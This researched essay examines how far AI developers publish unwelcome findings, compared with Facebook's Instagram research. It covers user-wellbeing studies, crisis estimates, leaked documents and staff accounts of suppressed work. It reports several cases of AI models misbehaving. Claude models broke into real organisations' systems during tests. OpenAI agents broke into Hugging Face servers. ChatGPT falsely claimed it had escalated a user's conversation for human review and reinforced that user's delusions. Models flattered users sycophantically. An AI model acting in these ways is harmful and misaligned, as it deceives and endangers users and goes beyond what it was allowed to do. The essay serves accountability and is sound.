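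In August, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review a draft of the risk report. The Next Web reports that the resulting text included a criticism that Anthropic had redacted a whole incident, among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A model's review of its own maker is weak assurance, but this complaint was specific, and publishing it went against the company's interest.

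*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* makes a broader case against secrecy. Security researchers who published software flaws faced legal threats at first, but their disclosures led to proper disclosure procedures and more secure products. That experience applies well to weak filters, which a company can repair, but poorly to instructions for making a pathogen, which no one can patch once they are public.

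The risk of misuse justifies withholding harmful instructions, exploits and sometimes the name of the model. It is seldom a good reason to withhold the fact that a model failed, and it is no reason to withhold figures on how many users feel worse after using a product.

### Alarm as advertising

The ability that makes an AI model dangerous can also be the one its customers want, whereas making girls dislike their bodies gave nobody a reason to spend more time on Instagram. A model that knows enough biology to help a terrorist also knows enough to help a drug company. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that the company offers only to trusted organisations because of this risk.

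Some critics think this explains why companies publish frightening results. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is an anecdote in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped the model. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Other critics say the alarm distracts from present harms. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, would discount nearly everything the companies say until someone independent has verified it.

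People often argue that caution costs AI developers money. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who argued that Anthropic gave up an enormous amount of revenue by not releasing its Mythos model to the public. The essay replies that the model may not have been ready, and that the announcement kept people excited in the meantime.

Later events partly support Wiblin. AISI's nine runs make it hard to argue that the hacking ability of these models was invented for publicity. When Anthropic did release a model of this class to everyone, as Fable 5, it added filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives the company's figure that more than 95% of sessions are unaffected. In the rest, some customers with harmless requests get a worse product, which is a real but modest drawback.

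A warning about an AI model's capabilities can be true and expensive to act on, and still be good publicity. This gives developers a motive for publishing capability results that Facebook never had for publishing its own research, though it doesn't show that they exaggerate. The motive doesn't extend to research on users, so a hundred pages on weapons and hacking are poor evidence that a company would be equally open about findings on lonely customers.

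Bad results about a model's tendencies are harder to use as marketing. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) took its headline from Anthropic's own finding that two models had, in some tests, knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. That finding is very unlikely to have attracted customers.

### What only the company can see

The comparison with Facebook is much stronger for evidence that outsiders can't see at all, such as records of how people use a chatbot. The developer knows how long each person talks to it, at what hour and about what. Facebook had to ask teenagers how they felt, but many chatbot users say how they feel without being asked.

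A developer can also change the product for only some users, as Instagram did when it hid the number of likes. It could, for example, have the chatbot end long late-night conversations for a random tenth of its users and see whether those users slept better. Academics can pay volunteers to use a chatbot or to stay off it, but they can't alter the product for a million people. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company using a powerful internal model to study users' emotional responses and make its service more engaging. If a company did this, outsiders would have no direct way of knowing.

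Internal tests can also go wrong unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns evaluations in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the company had noticed none of them until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

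Members of Congress then asked whether there were others, and a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists this among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found one more, from January 2026. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and reported finding nothing else as serious. This is a better record than Facebook's in 2021, since Anthropic searched and published its findings, but everyone else still had to rely on the company to choose where to look.

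METR has had some access to these records, at the companies' invitation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff used extensive private data and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for that judgment.

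### A weapons test and a survey of lonely teenagers

Suppose a developer surveys 5,000 teenage users of its chatbot and matches their answers to its logs. Among the 500 heaviest users, 40% say they often feel lonely, compared with 20% of the rest. The real virology scores of 0.81 and 0.87 make a useful comparison with these invented figures.

Neither result proves harm. The virology tasks test planning and knowledge, and a person with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic intends to drop another of its biological tests because it doubts that high scores mean the designs would work. The teenagers in the survey may be turning to the chatbot because they were already lonely. The developer could find out more about the first result by running a controlled trial of people doing biological tasks, and about the second by changing the chatbot for a randomly chosen group of users.

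Anthropic uses the virology scores in a decision it has already committed to making. Its policy ties weapons capabilities to safeguards, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It therefore applies filters, limits who can be exempted from them, and pays outsiders who find ways past them. The survey, by contrast, leads to action only if someone at the company decides that a doubled rate of loneliness is too high. The obvious remedies would also reduce use among its most devoted customers, and the chart could help someone suing the company.

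Before publishing the virology result, the developer has to remove the pathogens, the prompts and the detailed scenario. It can still publish the scores and its overall judgment, and have an independent expert vouch for what it withholds. The survey contains nothing useful to an attacker, so the developer only has to remove anything that could identify a child. It can then publish the questions, both percentages and a warning that the percentages don't establish cause.

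If the developer publishes neither its biology results nor the survey, people will ask why the system card has no section on biology, and outside researchers such as RAND's can test the model themselves. Nobody will ask about the survey, because nobody outside the company knows it exists. The company therefore has much less reason to publish the survey, even though it is much safer to publish.

### The closest match

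Of the kinds of AI safety research, research on users most resembles the Instagram studies. It uses the same methods to study similar people, many of them teenagers, and the best of it depends on data that only the company has. Publishing it would do little harm to anyone except the company.

If Facebook's offence was to withhold knowledge that only it could have, then AI developers' records of how they use their models internally are a closer match than their research on chatbot users. Outsiders can survey chatbot users themselves, but they can't do the same for a model used only inside the company.

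Facebook's knowledge was not quite that exclusive, because any university could have run similar surveys and focus groups. A university could not, however, have matched the answers to Facebook's logs or switched off likes, and academics who study chatbots face the same limits today. AI developers' internal records also differ from the Instagram research in ways that matter for disclosure. They mostly concern what a model might do to third parties, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that too much detail could help adversaries or misaligned models get around a company's safeguards.

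The objection does hold on a narrower point. A developer could most easily hide what happens inside the company, and with a powerful enough model, the consequences could be far worse than those of an unpublished survey. Facebook's case helps explain why a company might withhold research on its users, but Facebook never had a product that could break into other organisations' computers during a test.

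## What have AI developers published about their users' wellbeing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily published several studies of people who talk to chatbots about their personal problems. They have already been more open than Facebook, which kept its Instagram studies internal until they were leaked in 2021. But almost all the research that AI developers have volunteered comes from these two companies, and most of it describes what people type, with very little on how they are doing a month or a year later.

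### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a university research centre, released two linked papers. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used a language model to analyse more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. The model worked through a set of 25 questions, starting with broad ones, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent on the chatbot. If the answer was yes, it went on to narrower ones, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. The researchers published the questions, so anyone can apply them to other transcripts.

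The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day of the study, they added that day's 1,000 heaviest voice users to a group of "power users", which they compared with a random sample of the feature's users. Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority hardly ever showed any given sign of emotional use. In the top tenth the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over three months, most people's rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

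The researchers also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies. Power users were slightly more likely than the rest to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. OpenAI showed the survey only on its website, while the voice feature had started out on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the voice users OpenAI most wanted to reach. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotional use, which suggests that the automated questions detected real emotional use.

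Starting with the heaviest users is a sensible way to find a rare problem, but it can't show how common the problem is among other users.

### A month-long experiment

The second paper came from the same team. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a warmer one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

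By the end of the study, the average participant was slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because every group used it. The researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused the same changes.

More worryingly, they found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, and those with less social contact at the start tended to use it more. This part of the study therefore has the same weakness as Facebook's surveys, even though it was part of a randomised trial. Phang and colleagues give a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in social contact, so time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

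The random assignment allowed a fair comparison between voice and text, up to a point. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people in both voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though the advantage faded among those who spent the most time. But voice seems to have led people to talk for longer (about 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the warm one, compared with 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time may also remove part of the effect of voice.

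A bigger reason for caution is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the trial finished it. If ChatGPT upset some of those who left, the results look better than they should. Another is that the average participant was 40 years old and used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

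OpenAI could have run a far larger experiment on its existing users, but Phang and colleagues say that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. That is a good reason not to experiment in secret, but a company could still invite a few hundred thousand existing users to take part.

### How many people show signs of crisis

Neither paper estimated how many ChatGPT users were in serious trouble. OpenAI did so on 27 October 2025, while a family was suing it over a teenager's suicide. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three problems as percentages of ChatGPT's weekly users. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

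| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, on a wider definition |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

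Some people fall into more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people a week. The Australian Psychological Society did the same multiplication in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. It kept OpenAI's phrase "possible signs" in the text but dropped it from the headline, much as Facebook's own staff had dropped a qualification from theirs.

These figures depend heavily on how OpenAI defined what it was counting. Its count of users included only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while its count of messages also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could therefore count a message that hinted at suicidal thoughts without mentioning a plan, but not count the person who sent it. OpenAI gave no figure for users under the wider definition, but it would be higher than 0.15%.

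These figures depend just as heavily on the software that does the counting. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In an invented example, 50 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 30 other users would produce a total of 70, or 0.07%. Its error rate among unaffected users would be only three in 10,000, yet 43% of the people it flagged would be false alarms. If that error rate were ten in 10,000, the published figure would double to 0.14% with no increase in the number of people in distress.

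OpenAI says in its post that it tolerates some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, but it doesn't say how many of either there are, so readers can't tell whether 560,000 is too high or too low. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People with psychosis use popular software too, and OpenAI didn't compare its estimates with rates in the general population.

OpenAI estimated that an update to ChatGPT had cut the share of answers that broke the company's guidelines by about 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% where users seemed too attached to ChatGPT. It left out the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the updated version still broke the guidelines. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 50% of answers to 17.5%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

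OpenAI tested its new model on deliberately difficult conversations about severe mental health symptoms. Its automated graders judged that 92% of the answers followed the guidelines, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o instead, and counted 39% to 52% fewer bad answers, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time (random ratings would agree half the time). The clinicians' ratings are more persuasive evidence because they don't rely on one model marking another. But neither test measured what happened to the people who read ChatGPT's answers.

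### A former employee's objection

The day after OpenAI's post, according to Raicu, the *New York Times* published an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024. Adler objected that the company had released only a single snapshot, and he wanted to see trends over time and evidence of improvement.

The complaint is fair when applied to the figures on users, because OpenAI had published a before-and-after comparison of ChatGPT's answers but nothing to show whether more or fewer people were in crisis than six months earlier. OpenAI partly addressed this in its post, cautioning that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. That is true, but when statisticians change a definition, they routinely calculate the old and new measures side by side for a while so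 that readers can see how much of a change comes from the method. OpenAI holds the logs and could do the same. Otherwise, a company could improve its numbers by adjusting its classifier without anyone outside knowing.

Adler had reason to want more than assurances. Earlier that month, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he described going through more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

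When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, the chatbot told him that it had sent the conversation for urgent human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and later replies were no more relevant. Adler accepts that support staff receive an enormous number of messages and that many are not equipped to help people in crisis. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but user complaints are a kind of evidence that percentages leave out, and in October OpenAI did not say how many users had sent it similar ones.

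### Anthropic's studies

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) is based on a sample of 4,459,238 conversations with the company's chatbot. An automated classifier identified 131,484 of them, or 2.9%, in which people wanted relationship advice, coaching, counselling, company or romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

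The researchers also compared the tone of users' first three messages with that of their last three, and found that people tended to finish slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring", but the finding offers little reassurance. People usually describe a problem before they discuss it, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, so some improvement in tone is likely whatever Claude says. The comparison could also miss dependence, because a person who was becoming dependent on Claude might well end every conversation in a better mood.

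The study could not have detected this, because the researchers looked at single conversations and did not follow individual users. They also acknowledged that they did not study delusions or extreme patterns of use, so they left out the people who stood out in OpenAI's research three months earlier.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might be having a harmful influence, for example by distorting a user's picture of reality. About one conversation in 300 showed markers of severe vulnerability in the user, and roughly one in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorting reality. The researchers estimated that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user and 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

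These rates are for potential harm, and the observed rates of actual harm to users' judgement were lower. But about 40% of the conversations were about software development, where the risk was minimal. If every severe case came from the remaining 60%, the rate there would be closer to one in 800. A developer whose customers are mostly programmers will report a low overall rate even if its chatbot handles vulnerable people badly.

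Anthropic's most useful study is its latest, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and work each accounted for about a quarter of those requests, relationships for 12% and money for 11%.

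A classifier then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user more than the facts warranted. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. For example, Claude would agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

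Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for its next models. It then had the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic concedes that it changed many things between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training in particular. It also used one of its own models as the judge and checked only a small subset of the verdicts by hand.

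Anthropic found a fault, published an unflattering figure, described what it had done in response and tested the result. Facebook also found a fault, in Instagram, but did very little of the rest in public. Anthropic still can't say whether any user acted on the bad advice. It suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance, which would begin to answer that.

### The companies with the least to show

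Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, do not appear to have published comparable research on their chatbots' users. The gap matters most for companion chatbots, which people use mainly for company. Fang and colleagues cite estimates that people spend about four times as long with these chatbots as with ChatGPT, and that Character.AI handles 20,000 queries a second. In their trial, people who had used companion chatbots before tended to become more dependent on ChatGPT than other participants.

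Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply to products built for companionship or role-play. It trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, so the rate of such role-play it reports, below 0.1%, reflects its own rules as much as what people want. The best public figures on emotional attachment come from general-purpose assistants, where attachment is probably less common than on companion and role-play apps, which have disclosed the least.

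### The document that OpenAI did not publish

On 29 November 2026 the *New York Times* published "A.I. Is His Wingman", by Kashmir Hill. It follows a Manhattan hedge-fund worker in his late twenties who has spent months using ChatGPT and Claude for much of his dating life. They polish his profile, interpret messages from women and analyse transcripts of his dates. Hill also had an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given to the newspaper.

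*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the *Times*'s reporting on the document. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other problems between people. OpenAI's model behaviour team, which works on how ChatGPT responds, had reviewed the relationship advice and warned that ChatGPT could heighten a user's emotions, that it started analysing before it knew enough about the situation, and that it gave definite answers to questions that have none, such as "Will he love me again?"

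OpenAI told the *Times* that it was working with mental health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT handle difficult questions about relationships. According to Faisal, OpenAI did not say when the test would be ready. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their assistants can inflame tensions with overly categorical advice.

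OpenAI had already published a good deal about what people use ChatGPT for. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, it presented the largest study of consumer use to that date and stressed that most conversations were about everyday tasks. In the working paper behind it, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. A year later, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reported newer OpenAI figures, in which "practical advice" was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests.

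Set beside Anthropic's results, these numbers look contradictory, until one checks what each company was counting.

| Share | What it covers | Counted out of | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | Relationships and personal reflection | ChatGPT messages | OpenAI, September 2025 |
| 2.9% | Conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs | Claude conversations | Anthropic, June 2025 |
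| About 6% | "What should I do?" questions about the user's own life, including health, work and money | Claude conversations, one per user | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| About 7% | Relationships and other problems between people | ChatGPT conversations | Leaked document, November 2026 |
| About 15% | Life advice of all kinds | ChatGPT conversations | Leaked document, November 2026 |
| 28.1% | Practical advice | ChatGPT requests | OpenAI data reported by Rijo, October 2026 |

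The leaked 7% is more than three times the 1.9% that OpenAI had published for what sounds like the same subject. The gap doesn't prove the earlier figure was misleading. One figure counts conversations and the other counts messages, more than a year of growth may separate them, and a request to draft a text to an ex-boyfriend could count as writing in one study and as life advice in the other. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the definition behind the 15%. Until it does, the 2025 figure is weak evidence that people seldom bring their relationships to ChatGPT.

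The team's criticism of the advice is more important than the percentages, and OpenAI had published nothing equivalent. Its October 2025 post covered emergencies and excessive attachment to ChatGPT. Poor advice about a quarrel or a break-up is a much milder problem, but if 7% of conversations are about relationships and even a small fraction of the answers make matters worse, it could easily affect more people than the crises in OpenAI's table.

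OpenAI could safely have said so, as Anthropic had about a very similar fault in its own product seven months earlier. But the leaked document, as reported, is very different from the Instagram research, because it records a team's judgement of ChatGPT's answers and contains no evidence about what happened to the people who received them. Faisal gives no date for the document. If it was recent, OpenAI may have meant to publish the criticism with its new test.

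## Is there evidence that AI developers hold back unwelcome research?

The leaked ChatGPT document shows that OpenAI had unflattering findings it had not published, as any large company probably does. A more serious charge is selective publication, in which a company is more likely to publish findings that suit it, so even someone who reads everything it publishes gets the wrong impression. Current and former employees have described something like this at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their accounts deserve weight, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to confirm them.

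### Why the published record is not enough

Suppose a company finishes 20 studies of its chatbot, ten with favourable results and ten with unfavourable ones. It publishes nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones. Even if all 12 published studies are accurate and carefully done, a reader will find that 25% are unfavourable, when the true share is 50%.

Reading a company's published studies more closely won't show whether it held back unwelcome results. If a company has published 12 studies, three of them unfavourable, it may have done only those 12. It may also have done 20, got five unfavourable results and published 60% of each kind, or it may have withheld unfavourable results more often than favourable ones. To tell these cases apart, the reader needs to know how many studies the company did and how the unpublished ones turned out.

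Even a full list of finished studies would leave out any that lawyers or managers had talked researchers out of starting. Meta's researchers say this happened to them.

### Other reasons for a missing study

A company may have a good reason not to publish a study. The details might help an attacker, the staff might have run out of time, or the work might not be good enough. Each of these reasons would keep different kinds of studies out of the public record.

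| Explanation | Which studies would be missing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial suppression | Unfavourable ones, including sound and harmless ones | Similar favourable studies go missing just as often |
| Security | Those with details useful to an attacker | The company also withholds a version without the details |
| Lack of time | Unfinished work of every kind | Staff had finished the study |
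| Quality control | Weak studies, whatever they found | The company publishes equally weak favourable studies |

Lack of time is a real problem at these companies. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter from 60 UK lawmakers about the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did publish the report, so it was delayed rather than suppressed. But companies choose their own launch dates, so they are partly responsible for the shortage of time.

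Quality control can also hide suppression. If reviewers ask for a second dataset only when a result makes the company look bad, the published record will be skewed even though each request sounds reasonable.

### The complaints from OpenAI's staff

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he told colleagues that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported this in December and said at least one other team member had also left. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. They said the company preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to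 60 minutes a day.

Cunningham was in a good position to know. His METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, lists research he co-wrote at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, and earlier jobs at Facebook and Twitter.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that he was not against discussing hard subjects, but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for the results of putting AI into the world. Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks* adds that he wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as raise problems.

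That is a sensible view of what a company should work on, but it would be a bad rule for what to publish. If researchers could report a problem only when they had a remedy, the problems nobody knows how to solve would be disclosed last. Kwon did not say OpenAI followed such a rule, though his message, as reported, doesn't exclude it.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. The team still addresses jobs, and one of its labour economists speaks about the labour market in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). But a company can produce more research and be just as selective about what it releases. The company in the example could double its number of studies, keep the same release rates, and still have a public record that was 25% unfavourable.

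Two people who left OpenAI earlier offer some support for Cunningham's account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that staff had become wary of publishing research on AI's risks, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company published. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, left in October 2024. eWeek quotes him as saying that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

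In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage said it was reasonable for a company to place some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also said he didn't have time to do some of the research he thought important.

These accounts make it likely that OpenAI's concern for its image affected what its researchers could publish. Security is a poor explanation for caution about publishing research on job losses, since such research gives an attacker nothing useful, and OpenAI had published a well-known paper in 2023 on which occupations AI might affect most. Quality control is harder to rule out, because none of the accounts identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to release and that outsiders could assess.

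A more recent dispute does concern confidentiality. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests.

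Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was protecting dangerous details, trade secrets or its reputation. METR had already published a detailed report in late August, so the dispute did not keep the break-in from the public.

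### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The complaints about Google DeepMind concern formal rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had made it harder to publish research, citing interviews with seven of its current and former scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which the scientists said were meant to protect the company's lead. Another summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions that certain papers faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals.

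Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. Google researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind most of today's AI tools, but the company was slow to profit from it. After that mistake, Google has good reason to keep new techniques to itself, even when a paper about them would make it look good.

According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed less well, a claim that fits selective publication better. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is odd if the aim was to make Google look better than its rivals. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to avoid a public exchange of attacks or, for security, to give OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses. Neither reason would justify hiding poor results for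 Google's own models.

According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind responded that its process lets researchers know early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Early notice would help researchers plan their work, but they could also use it to avoid subjects that the company won't let them publish. The number of papers has the same weakness as OpenAI's reply, because a total doesn't show which papers are missing.

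An embargo does less damage than suppression, provided the papers eventually appear. Suppose the company in the example finished its 20 studies at a steady pace over two years, released the favourable ones at once and held each unfavourable one for six months. After two years, readers would have all ten favourable studies and seven or eight of the unfavourable ones. About 43% of the published studies would then be unfavourable, which is much closer than 25% to the true share of 50%. However, developers replace their models so quickly that a finding published six months late may describe a product that few people still use.

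In 2026 Google also moved the people who do much of this research. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the company was transferring a "responsibility" team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared the team would lose its independence. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

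So Google does study harm to its users, although it seems to publish little of this research. Of these cases, it is the closest parallel to Facebook, but the parallel is incomplete because nobody outside Google knows what the studies found. They may be small, unfinished or reassuring. The transfer gave the people who manage Google's lobbying an interest in what the team publishes, but nobody has shown that it stopped a study from appearing.

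DeepMind's researchers may also be less willing than OpenAI's to complain in public. Many signed contracts that forbid them to criticise the company, even after they leave. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google told the *Washington Post* that it does not plan to enforce the clause after people leave. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. If few DeepMind researchers complain openly about suppressed work, that is weak evidence that the company suppresses little.

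### Counting the papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what companies neglect. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading US universities. They used keywords and then an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories by title and abstract.

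They also searched every title and abstract in the collection for terms linked to high-risk uses and problems that matter once a product is on sale. These included medical settings, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. When a paper came from several institutions, the researchers divided the credit according to the number of authors from each.

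By this count, 4% of company papers dealt with any of the high-risk areas, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of products in use. Dividing their counts for each subject by each group's total output gives less clear results.

| Subject | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
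|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any high-risk area | 67 | 4.4% | 217 | 6.1% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

Companies wrote relatively little about medicine and misinformation. But they covered sycophancy and persuasion about as often as universities did, and their models' errors twice as often, even though errors are an unflattering subject. If the five companies had matched the universities' overall rate, they would have published about 93 papers on high-risk areas in just over five years, instead of 67.

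The study is limited as evidence of suppression because it classifies papers by subject, not by result, and a paper on persuasion may find that a model is harmless. The researchers also counted only published papers, so they could not tell whether a company had suppressed a study or never begun it. They suggest that commercial incentives influenced what companies chose to study, as did a belief that the greatest danger lies in powerful future models. If they are right, many of the missing papers were never written.

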